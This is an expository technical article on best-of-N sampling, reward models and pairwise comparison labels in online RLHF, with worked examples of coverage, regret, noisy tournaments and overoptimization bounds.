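# Best-of-N sampling and reward oracles in online RLHF with pairwise labels

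## Online RLHF, pairwise labels and best-of-N

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three basic steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model.

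The preferences usually come as pairwise labels, where an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People find this easier than writing an ideal answer or giving a calibrated score. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes an example from the PRISM dataset in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not how much better the second answer was.

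Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to improve output. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Theoretical analyses of it usually assume that the learner gets a numerical score for every response, but annotators in RLHF usually only pick the better response in each pair. How much the lack of scores matters depends on what the learner would use them for.

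### One round of online RLHF

Formally, a language model is a policy π: for a prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. In the outline that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a round of online RLHF runs like this:

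1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses to it from the current policy.
3. Obtain a label saying which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. Update the policy against the new reward model, and return to step 1.

Updating a large model after every label would be expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) therefore distinguishes a sequential setting, with one pair per update, from a batch setting, in which the learner collects many labelled pairs between updates. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes the same batch loop and lets the two responses in a pair come from different policies. It cites Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2 as models that the loop significantly improved.

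Offline RLHF skips the return to step 1, so the learner trains on a fixed set of labels. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) treats offline training as the special case of its formal protocol in which every labelled response comes from π_ref. If π_ref almost never produces a certain excellent answer, an offline learner will almost never receive a label on it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly states that offline methods can only reach behaviour that the initial model and the preference data support well.

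Going online loosens this constraint but doesn't remove it. The loop above labels whatever the current policy happens to produce, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) attributes the sample inefficiency of standard online training to this passivity. Deliberate exploration goes further by choosing responses based on how informative their labels would be.

In practice, online RLHF may need far fewer labels than offline RLHF. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma models online with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Their algorithm also models its own uncertainty about reward, chooses informative comparisons and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal, so the tenfold reduction doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples. Their thousandfold reduction at a million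 labels is an extrapolation.

### From labels to a policy

To learn anything from a label, one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It posits a true reward r*(x,y) for every response and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ at

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 1/2. As the gap in reward grows, the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred approaches 1. Maximum likelihood fits a reward model r̂ by choosing the one that makes the observed labels most probable. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so the labels cannot determine the absolute level of r* for a prompt.

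Suppose a prompt asks for a short program, only three responses are possible, and a program's true reward is the fraction of ten unit tests it passes. Program a passes two tests, b five and c all ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who compares b with c picks c with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. About 38 in 100 labels will therefore favour the worse program, which is noise that the learner has to average out.

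The next ingredient is an objective for the policy. Maximizing r̂ outright is risky, because r̂ is imperfect and the policy can drift towards responses that r̂ overrates. RLHF therefore usually charges the policy for leaving π_ref. With the true reward in place of r̂, the KL-regularized objective is

J_β(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses from π, the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. The maximizer has a closed form:

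π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the toy case, with invented reference probabilities:

| Program | r* | π_ref | π* at β = 0.5 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
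| c | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy still returns the worst program half the time, because the objective it maximizes also penalizes moving away from π_ref. A theorem about that objective therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy than this one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses the closed form in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for real text, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ the loss is

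−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimizing the DPO loss over the dataset trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. Online DPO runs the same update inside the online RLHF loop, using newly labelled responses.

### Three uses of best-of-N

Best-of-N appears at three different points in this process, and people use the same name for all of them.

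At inference time, best-of-N sampling chooses an answer for a user. The algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) draws N independent responses from π_ref, queries r̂ for the score of each, and returns the response with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but each answer requires N generations. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques.

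Best-of-N sampling also produces training data. In what practitioners call rejection sampling, a developer generates N responses to each of many prompts, scores them with a reward model, and fine-tunes the model on the best ones. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, according to Lambert. "The best" can mean the top response for each prompt or the top K across the whole batch. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, keeping the top five overall takes two responses from one prompt and none from the prompt whose best response scored only 0.6. Developers hope that a single response from the fine-tuned model will be about as good as the best of N from the old one.

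The remaining use of best-of-N sampling is to choose which responses to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study the two dominant methods in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. Both draw N candidates and take the best as the preferred response. "Best-vs-Random" pairs it with a random other candidate, and "Best-vs-Worst" with the worst. With N = 2, both reduce to an ordinary comparison of two samples. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) lists best-against-worst pairing among the popular heuristics for exploration in online RLHF.

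If a human ranks all N candidates, the ranking already contains the pairwise label. If a reward model picks two candidates and a human compares them, the comparison adds new information, but only about that pair.

### What the learner may query

Guarantees in this field differ less in their algorithms than in what they let the learner ask for. Four kinds of access recur.

| Access | What the learner receives | Concrete source | Example of its use |
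|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Responses from π_ref, without any score | A language model that returns text | Foster and colleagues, for the cost of generating candidates |
| Learned reward model | The estimate r̂(x,y) for a response | A network fitted to earlier pairwise labels | Huang and colleagues, for selection at inference time |
| Reward oracle | A number, possibly noisy, whose mean is r*(x,y) | A unit test suite or a proof checker | Foster and colleagues, for online training |
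| Comparison oracle | A label saying which of two responses is better | An annotator who picks one of two answers | Chen and colleagues, for online training |

Samples alone don't show which responses are better, so sampling is normally combined with another row of the table. Huang and colleagues call their combination the sample-and-evaluate framework. For each response drawn from π_ref, the learner can see r̂ and the probability that π_ref gave to the response. They measure an algorithm's efficiency by the number of draws. Foster and colleagues count draws from the model and queries to the reward oracle separately, because human labels and formal checks are often scarcer than computation, and an algorithm can need few of one but many of the other.

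A reward oracle and a learned reward model are different assumptions, though they are easy to confuse because both return a number for a single response. Program b, from the earlier example, passes five of ten tests, so running one test chosen at random returns 1 half the time and 0 half the time. This procedure is a noisy reward oracle, and averaging over enough runs recovers the true value of 0.5.

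Suppose instead that a learned reward model r̂ scores b at 0.9 and c at 0.7. Querying it again returns the same scores. Best-of-N with these scores returns b whenever b is among the candidates, and a larger N makes b more likely to be returned. This is how overoptimization begins, in which true quality falls because selection optimizes a flawed score too strongly. A theorem that assumes a reward oracle therefore does not carry over to a system that has only r̂, however accurate r̂ is on average.

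Some tasks also have no reward oracle. Liu and colleagues observe that checkers returning 0 or 1 work where a program can verify the output, mainly in mathematics and coding, but do not measure helpfulness, safety, tone or style. For those qualities, the learner usually has to rely on pairwise comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues assume an oracle that identifies the best of N candidates without revealing any score. This oracle fits none of the four rows. With error-free pairwise labels, a knockout tournament would find the winner in N − 1 comparisons. With Bradley–Terry noise, program c would lose a single match against b about 38% of the time, so finding the winner reliably takes repeated labels on the same pair.

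### Coverage and regret

Nearly every guarantee involves coverage and regret, both defined relative to a comparator policy π*. Coverage describes how well π_ref represents the behaviour of π*, and regret describes how far the algorithm falls short of π*. The comparator can be the KL-regularized optimum from above, but it need not be.

The first comparator, π*, always returns program c. The reference policy produces c with probability 0.05, so the ratio π*(c|x)/π_ref(c|x) is 1/0.05 = 20, and it takes 20 draws from π_ref on average to get the first c. Average coverage, C, is the mean of this ratio over responses drawn from π*, and uniform coverage, C_∞, is its maximum. Both equal 20 for this comparator. Despite the name, a large coverage coefficient means that π_ref covers the comparator badly.

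The two coefficients differ when the comparator spreads its probability across programs. For the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.5, the ratios for a, b and c are about 0.7, 1.3 and 3.5. Uniform coverage C_∞ is 3.5, while average coverage C is only 1.4, because the comparator seldom returns the program with the largest ratio. At β = 0.1 both rise back to roughly 19. A guarantee that needs only small C is therefore stronger than one that needs small C_∞, because it also applies to comparators that have large ratios only on programs they rarely return.

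Regret is the comparator's performance minus the algorithm's. A draw from π_ref earns an expected reward of 0.7·0.2 + 0.25·0.5 + 0.05·1 = 0.315. The comparator that always returns c earns 1, so the regret of π_ref is 0.685. Best-of-4 with the true test results as scores earns about 0.52, so its regret is about 0.48.

Online training is usually measured by cumulative regret, the sum of the regret from each of T rounds. A learner that never improved on π_ref would add 0.685 every round, so its total would grow in proportion to T. Theorists look for totals that grow more slowly, for instance in proportion to √T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

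Regret also depends on the objective. Foster and colleagues measure it in the KL-regularized objective J_β, which penalizes both the comparator and the algorithm for deviating from π_ref. At β = 0.5, the optimum scores about 0.369, and π_ref, which incurs no penalty, scores 0.315. With the same policy and the same programs, the regret of π_ref is therefore 0.054 instead of 0.685, which makes it look nearly optimal rather than poor.

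## Best-of-N with a perfect scorer

Best-of-N is easiest to analyse when the scorer ranks any two responses to a prompt the same way r* does. It then always picks the best of the N candidates, and the output distribution has an exact formula.

### The output distribution

Assume for now that scores are continuous, so no two candidates tie. For a response y, let F(y) be its quantile, the probability that a fresh draw from π_ref scores no higher than y. A response with F(y) = 0.9 is at least as good as 90% of what the model produces. If y is drawn from π_ref, its quantile is uniform between 0 and 1.

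The best of N candidates has a quantile below t only if all N candidates do, which happens with probability t^N. Differentiating gives the density N·t^(N−1), so best-of-N samples from

π_N(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·N·F(y)^(N−1).

At N = 4, a median response becomes half as likely as before and a response at the very top becomes four times as likely. The multiplier never exceeds N. If best-of-N is the comparator policy, its uniform coverage C_∞ is therefore N, and its average coverage C is N²/(2N−1), or roughly N/2.

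The win rate of best-of-N against a single draw from π_ref is the average quantile of its output, which is N/(N+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain this without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If we draw N+1 responses and give N to best-of-N and one to the baseline, the baseline wins only if its response is the best, which has probability 1/(N+1).

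The KL divergence of best-of-N from π_ref is the average of log(N·F^(N−1)) over the outputs of best-of-N. The average of log F over these outputs is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, in natural logarithms.

| N | Win rate, continuous scores | KL, continuous scores | Win rate, three programs | KL, three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 1.58 |
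| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 2.78 |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the compute needed for generation and adds about four percentage points to the win rate. The KL divergence from π_ref grows only with the logarithm of N, so by this measure the output stays fairly close to π_ref even when N is large.

### When the formulas are only upper bounds

The last two columns of the table are for the three programs from the earlier example, which π_ref produces with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Both figures are lower there because the candidates can include the same program more than once, and a repeat doesn't add another option.

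For a finite set of responses with distinct rewards, Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution

π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F⁻(y) is the probability that a draw from π_ref scores strictly lower than y. Program b has F = 0.95 and F⁻ = 0.70, so best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.57. It returns a with probability 0.24 and c with probability 0.19.

Many papers had used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. In their simplest counterexample, the model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However large N gets, the KL divergence stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the win rate below 0.75, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overestimates the KL divergence for the three programs. Best-of-N can't exceed log 20 ≈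 3.00, the KL divergence of a policy that always returns c, but the formula already gives 3.17 at N = 64.

The formula's error depends on how likely individual responses are. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when N²δ is much smaller than 1. That condition is plausible for a long essay, where the model would hardly ever write the same text twice, but it fails for short factual answers. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at N of only about 20. The win-rate formula is also an upper bound, but the bound on its error is smaller, at (N−1)δ/2.

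The mistake made best-of-N look worse than it is. Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. Those who used the formula overstated best-of-N's divergence, so its true curve is at least as good as the ones they published.

A bound on KL divergence also limits how much reward best-of-N can gain. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that expected true reward can exceed that of π_ref by at most R_max·√(KL/2). For best-of-4 on the three programs, this limit is 0.48 and the actual gain is 0.21. With the formula's KL value at N = 64, the limit is 1.26·R_max, which is useless because the reward can't rise by more than R_max.

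### A ranking is enough

The distribution π_N depends on the scores only through F, and F depends only on their order. Any increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves the output of best-of-N unchanged. For example, scoring the programs 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 gives the same result as scoring them 1, 10 and a million. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this fact to criticize squared error as a measure of a reward model's quality. Multiplying r̂ by ten changes its squared error but not which response best-of-N selects.

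Best-of-N suits a learner with only pairwise labels because it doesn't depend on the absolute level of r*, which such labels can't determine. The KL-regularized optimum, by contrast, depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β. Keeping the top K responses across a batch of prompts requires comparing scores between prompts, so adding a constant to the scores for one prompt can change the selection.

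Stopping rules can also need more than a ranking. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with "rewind-and-repeat", which draws responses until one reaches a threshold score. Setting the threshold to admit the top sixteenth of responses requires knowing where that sixteenth begins. With this threshold, rewind-and-repeat takes 16 draws on average and achieves a win rate of 0.97 and a KL divergence of 2.77, while best-of-16 achieves a win rate of 0.94 and a KL divergence of 1.84. Rewind-and-repeat thus wins more often for the same average number of draws, but if its threshold were lowered to match best-of-16's KL divergence, its win rate would be only 0.92.

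A ranking determines which response best-of-N returns, but not how much better that response is. If program c had a true reward of 0.51 instead of 1.0, best-of-4 would return each program as often as before, but its expected reward would fall from 0.52 to 0.43. Anyone deciding whether 64 draws are worth the compute needs to know how large the reward differences are.

### Accurate scorers and slow training

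Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair as r* does is optimal for best-of-N, meaning no other reward model yields higher expected true reward at the same N. This holds because, in any set of candidates, the response with the highest r̂ also has the highest r*, and no selection rule can do better. The proposition doesn't cover learned scorers that misorder some pairs.

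The same reward model can be a poor choice for training. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps that raise the expected score. If the policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same score, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of r̂ over responses from the initial policy. Cutting v by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound on training time by ten.

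Perfect accuracy doesn't prevent slow training, because a scorer can rank every response correctly while giving the likely ones nearly equal scores. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response to each prompt, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that misorders almost every pair of responses can make it fast. Training is fast with the inaccurate model because it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

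Their experiments show a milder version of this. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model by policy gradient, with an existing reward model called ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. One scorer preserved ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between rewards. On a common scale, its variance was 0.11, while the learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs from the initial policy correctly. Early in training, the perfectly accurate scorer raised true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. With longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, as one would expect from overoptimization.

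Rankings are therefore enough for selection, but the gaps between scores also matter when a developer trains a policy on those scores.

### Replacing the scorer with comparisons

Best-of-N needs only a ranking, so a comparison oracle with noiseless labels can replace the scorer. A knockout tournament finds the best candidate in N−1 comparisons. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) gives the same count for comparing the candidates in sequence and discarding the loser each time. No method can guarantee finding the best candidate with fewer comparisons, because every other candidate has to lose at least once.

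Either procedure returns the response that a perfect scorer would have picked, so every formula above still holds. Choosing among 16 candidates takes 15 labels instead of 16 scores. Ranking all the candidates would require more labels, but best-of-N only needs the winner.

Real labels are noisy, and noise accumulates over a tournament. If the best of 16 responses wins each comparison with probability 0.8, it survives all four rounds of a knockout with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. A random pick would find it about 6% of the time, so the knockout's 15 labels help a lot, but the knockout still eliminates the best response more often than not.

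If the majority of nine labels decides each match, the best response's probability of winning rises to 0.98 for a match and 0.92 for the whole tournament. The total number of labels increases to 135.

One can do slightly better by repeating matches more often in later rounds, which adds few labels because those rounds have fewer matches. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. In the 16-response example, taking the majority of 7, 9, 11 and 13 labels per match in successive rounds uses 127 labels in total and finds the best response with probability 0.93. The paper's algorithm also ends a match early once one side's lead is convincing.

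These figures assume that errors are independent. This is reasonable when different annotators judge the same pair, but less so for an automated judge. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) runs knockout tournaments in which a language model compares the answers. The judge's sampling temperature is 0.1, so repeated calls tend to return the same verdict. If it gets a pair wrong once, it will probably do so again, and a majority vote can't correct the error. In these experiments, letting the judge reason step by step before choosing worked better than asking for a direct verdict, especially with more computation.

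### How many labels a noisy maximum needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, study the case in which every label is wrong with the same known probability p. To find the best of N responses with a small error probability δ, the best possible method needs about

N·log(1/δ) / D labels on average, where D = (1−2p)·log((1−p)/p).

The formula becomes exact as δ goes to zero. With N = 16, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.08, it gives 49 labels, compared with 135 for the simple tournament, but this δ is too large to take the figure literally. A separate lower bound, which holds at any δ, shows that any method needs at least about 22 labels on average to guarantee 92% reliability. Their algorithm saves labels by finding the best response in a small random subset, comparing the other candidates with it, and holding a tournament only among those that appear to beat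 it.

They obtain the same formula for a learner that receives noisy readings of single items. Suppose each response is either correct or incorrect, and a checker reports which, with error probability p. To leading order, deciding whether any of the N responses is correct takes as many readings as finding a maximum takes comparisons. This suggests that most of the queries are needed because of noise, and few because the learner has to ask about pairs. It doesn't prove that scores and comparisons are interchangeable, because the two tasks differ.

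Choosing each pair after seeing the earlier labels matters much more. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) shows that a learner who can do this needs a number of labels proportional to N. If the learner must fix all the pairs in advance, the number grows with N². Those pairs must include every possible one, or 120 pairs for 16 candidates, because any two responses could be the best two and there may be no way to tell which is better without comparing them directly.

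Some uses of best-of-N keep several responses per prompt, for example to build a fine-tuning set. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) extends the tournament to this case by splitting the candidates into groups of about 2k, keeping k from each group, and repeating until only k remain. Finding the approximate top k then takes only slightly more comparisons than finding a single approximate winner, with log(k/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

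### Near ties

Bradley–Terry labels become noisier as two responses get closer in reward, so a fixed error probability describes them poorly. The better response wins 80% of comparisons when the reward gap is about 1.39, but only 52.5% when the gap is 0.1. At that smaller gap, nine labels identify the better response only 56% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 1,100 labels for that one match. Falahatgar and colleagues point out that methods that must find the true maximum never finish when two responses are exactly tied.

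The scale of r* matters again once labels are noisy. Doubling all the rewards would make the labels more reliable, so finding the best response would take fewer labels, even though the best response itself would stay the same.

Choosing the worse of two nearly tied responses does little harm. Falahatgar and colleagues therefore look for an ε-maximum, a response that the true best beats with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Their knockout tournament finds one with probability at least 1−δ using on the order of (N/ε²)·log(1/δ) comparisons, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee holds for the Bradley–Terry model and a wider class of models in which win probabilities are consistent with a single ranking and change gradually along it.

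Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward of an ε-maximum falls short of the best candidate's by at most log((1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε)), which is about 4ε, or about 0.2 for ε = 0.05. Noisy pairwise labels can therefore reproduce best-of-N to any desired precision, but the number of labels needed per candidate includes a factor of 1/ε², which is 400 for ε = 0.05, before constants. Few developers would buy that many human labels to answer one prompt. Fitting a reward model spreads the cost of labels over many prompts, but the scorer is then no longer perfect.

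## Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Drawing more candidates never lowers the expected quality of the answer with a perfect scorer, but it can with a learned reward model r̂, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that r̂ badly overrates. Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a learner with sample-and-evaluate access. They measure regret in expected true reward for a single output.

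The reward model r̂ is taken as given, and its quality is measured by its mean squared error ε_RM² over responses drawn from π_ref. The number of pairwise labels needed to reach a given ε_RM is a separate question. Because the mean weights each response by its probability under π_ref, a small ε_RM still allows large errors on rare responses. Suppose R_max = 1, ε_RM = 0.01 and r̂ is wrong about only one response. If π_ref produces that response a quarter of the time, r̂ can be off by 0.02. If π_ref produces it once in 10,000 draws, r̂ can be off by 1, the whole range of the reward.

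### One overrated response

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows how such an error affects best-of-N:

| Response | Probability under π_ref | r* | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Overrated | 1/20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| All others | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The reward model is very accurate on average, with ε_RM just under 0.01. Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever that response is among the candidates. Otherwise, it returns the good response if the candidates include it.

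The expected true reward is 0.25 for a single draw and 0.99 for best-of-16. It falls to 0.61 at N = 10,000, where 39% of samples contain the overrated response, and to 0.01 at N = 100,000. The average r̂ of the output keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only r̂ would see steady improvement and miss this simple case of overoptimization.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Some regret is inevitable when the scores are wrong, whatever the algorithm. Suppose that r̂ gives every response a score of 0.5, and that π_ref produces a response g a quarter of the time. With ε_RM = 0.01, the true reward of g could be 0.52 or 0.48, and the learner can't tell which from any query available to it. It should always return g in the first case and never in the second. Whatever probability it gives to g, its regret is at least 0.01 in one of the two cases.

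Huang and colleagues prove a general version. For any algorithm, and any coverage level C of at least 16 that π_ref allows, there is a problem on which its regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε_RM²).

The comparator in that problem has average coverage of at most C. In the proof, r̂ is zero everywhere, so the scores carry no information, and the true reward depends on what the algorithm does. If the algorithm moves far from π_ref, the true reward is low on the responses it favours, so π_ref does better. If it stays close to π_ref, some comparator further away does better.

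This floor doesn't depend on N, so extra computation can't lower it. Only a more accurate reward model or a reference policy with better coverage can reduce it.

### The upper bound for best-of-N

For best-of-N, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

R_max·C·log(R_max/ε_RM)/N + √(N·ε_RM²),

provided that N is at least of order C·log(R_max/ε_RM).

The term with N in the denominator accounts for the reward lost when none of the N candidates is good enough. It can be derived from a procedure that uses the same candidates to imitate the comparator. The procedure goes through them in turn, accepting each with probability proportional to π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Probabilities can't exceed 1, so it has to cap this ratio at some level M. The cap loses at most a fraction C/M of the comparator's probability, and the chance that the procedure accepts nothing is roughly exp(−N/M). Setting M to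 about N/log(R_max/ε_RM) makes that chance negligible and the lost fraction about C·log(R_max/ε_RM)/N. Each unit of lost probability lowers the expected reward by at most R_max. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest r̂, so its r̂ score is at least as high as the imitation's.

The term √(N·ε_RM²) bounds how much r̂ can overrate the response that best-of-N returns. The proof uses a change of measure to rewrite an average over best-of-N outputs as a weighted average over draws from π_ref, where the error of r̂ is known. The weight on a response y is w(y) = π_N(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π_N is the output distribution of best-of-N under r̂.

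1. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y. This has probability at most N·π_ref(y|x), so w(y) ≤ N, whatever the scores are.
2. Rewriting the average error in terms of π_ref and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E_{π_N}|r̂ − r*| = E_{π_ref}[w·|r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(E_{π_ref}[w²])·ε_RM.
3. The average of w² over π_ref equals the average of w over π_N, which is at most N. The average error on the output is therefore at most √N·ε_RM, or √(N·ε_RM²).

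By the same argument, r̂ underestimates the comparator's reward by at most √(C·ε_RM²) on average. The theorem requires N to exceed C, so this error does not increase the order of the bound.

### Choosing N

The table uses C = 4, R_max = 1 and ε_RM = 0.01, with all the unknown constants set to one. It lists the two terms, their sum, and the actual regret in the example with one overrated response.

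| N | Cost of missing good responses | Cost of overrating | Bound | Regret in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.004 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The bound is smallest near N = 240, at about 0.23, while the floor with the same convention is √(4·0.0001) = 0.02. At N = 10,000 the bound slightly exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since regret can't exceed R_max. The example's regret is much lower than the bound at every N because the bound must hold for every problem with the same C and ε_RM.

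In general, the best N is of order (R_max·C·log(R_max/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3), which gives regret of order

(R_max·C·ε_RM²·log(R_max/ε_RM))^(1/3).

Ignoring the logarithm, regret shrinks in proportion to ε_RM^(2/3), while the floor shrinks in proportion to ε_RM. A better reward model therefore lowers the regret of tuned best-of-N by a smaller factor than it lowers the floor. If ε_RM falls tenfold to 0.001, the floor also falls tenfold, to 0.002, but the smallest value of the bound falls only fourfold, to 0.057. Reaching that value takes about 1,450 draws.

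A developer can't determine the right N this way because C and ε_RM are unknown and vary between prompts, so an N that suits one prompt may be far too large for another.

### Why tuning N isn't enough

Huang and colleagues show that for every N, there are problems with small average coverage on which best-of-N has regret of order ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is therefore not just the result of a loose proof, though looseness may still affect the size of the gap between 0.23 and 0.02.

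This rate comes from combining two problems, overrated responses and good responses that are too rare. An overrated response causes best-of-N regret of about √N·ε_RM if it is just common enough to turn up in N draws. To see the effect of rarity, suppose that the comparator returns a response worth 1 with probability 1/(2N), that π_ref produces such a response with probability 1/(4N²), and that everything else is worth 0. Even with perfect scores, N draws contain a good response with probability at most 1/(4N), so the regret is at least 1/(4N). The regret can therefore be at least a constant times ε_RM^(2/3) for any N, because of rare good responses when N is below ε_RM^(−2/3) and because of the overrated response when N is above it.

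The hard problem can change with N, so the theorem rules out any method that sets N from C and ε_RM alone. But on a particular problem, someone who could check true quality might still find an N that works very well.

Average coverage is what makes the problem with rare good responses possible. The comparator is 2N times as likely as π_ref to return a good response, yet it does so rarely enough that C is only about 2. Uniform coverage C_∞, the largest ratio, is 2N. If C_∞ is small, best-of-N has a much better guarantee. For N of at least C_∞, its regret is at most of order

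R_max·exp(−N/C_∞) + √(N·ε_RM²).

The chance of missing the comparator's responses now shrinks exponentially with N, because each draw can serve as a draw from the comparator with probability at least 1/C_∞. When N is about C_∞·log(R_max/ε_RM), regret is of order √(C_∞·ε_RM²·log(R_max/ε_RM)), which matches the floor's dependence on ε_RM up to the logarithm. With C_∞ = 4 and the other numbers as before, about 20 draws reduce the bound to 0.05.

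Language models often lack uniform coverage. Under the KL-regularized optimum, a few rare responses can have very large ratios while the average stays modest. With C_∞ = 512, for example, the uniform-coverage bound never falls below about 0.44, and the bound based on C = 4 is better.

### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-N, N controls both how many responses the learner samples and how strongly it relies on r̂. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two separately. "Pessimism" means discounting high estimates when the evidence for them is weak.

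The algorithm aims at the policy p that maximizes

E_p[r̂] − β·D_χ²(p ‖ π_ref), where D_χ²(p ‖ π_ref) = ½·(C(p) − 1)

and C(p) is the policy's own average coverage. This penalty suits the problem because, by the change of measure above, r̂ can overrate the responses of p by at most √(C(p)·ε_RM²) on average. The objective thus charges a policy for the same quantity that determines how misleading its scores can be. Its maximizer is

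π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max{0, (r̂(x,y) − λ)/β},

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response that scores below λ gets probability zero. Above λ, the multiplier on a response's original probability grows in a straight line with its score.

The learner can't compute λ exactly, since that would require summing over all possible responses. The algorithm estimates it and then samples from the resulting policy:

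1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them.
2. Find the λ̂ at which the average of max{0, (r̂ − λ̂)/β} over these responses equals 1. The average falls as λ̂ rises, so sorting the scores and scanning through them finds the answer quickly.
3. Set M = (R_max − λ̂)/β, the largest multiplier any response could have.
4. Go through up to N fresh draws, accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
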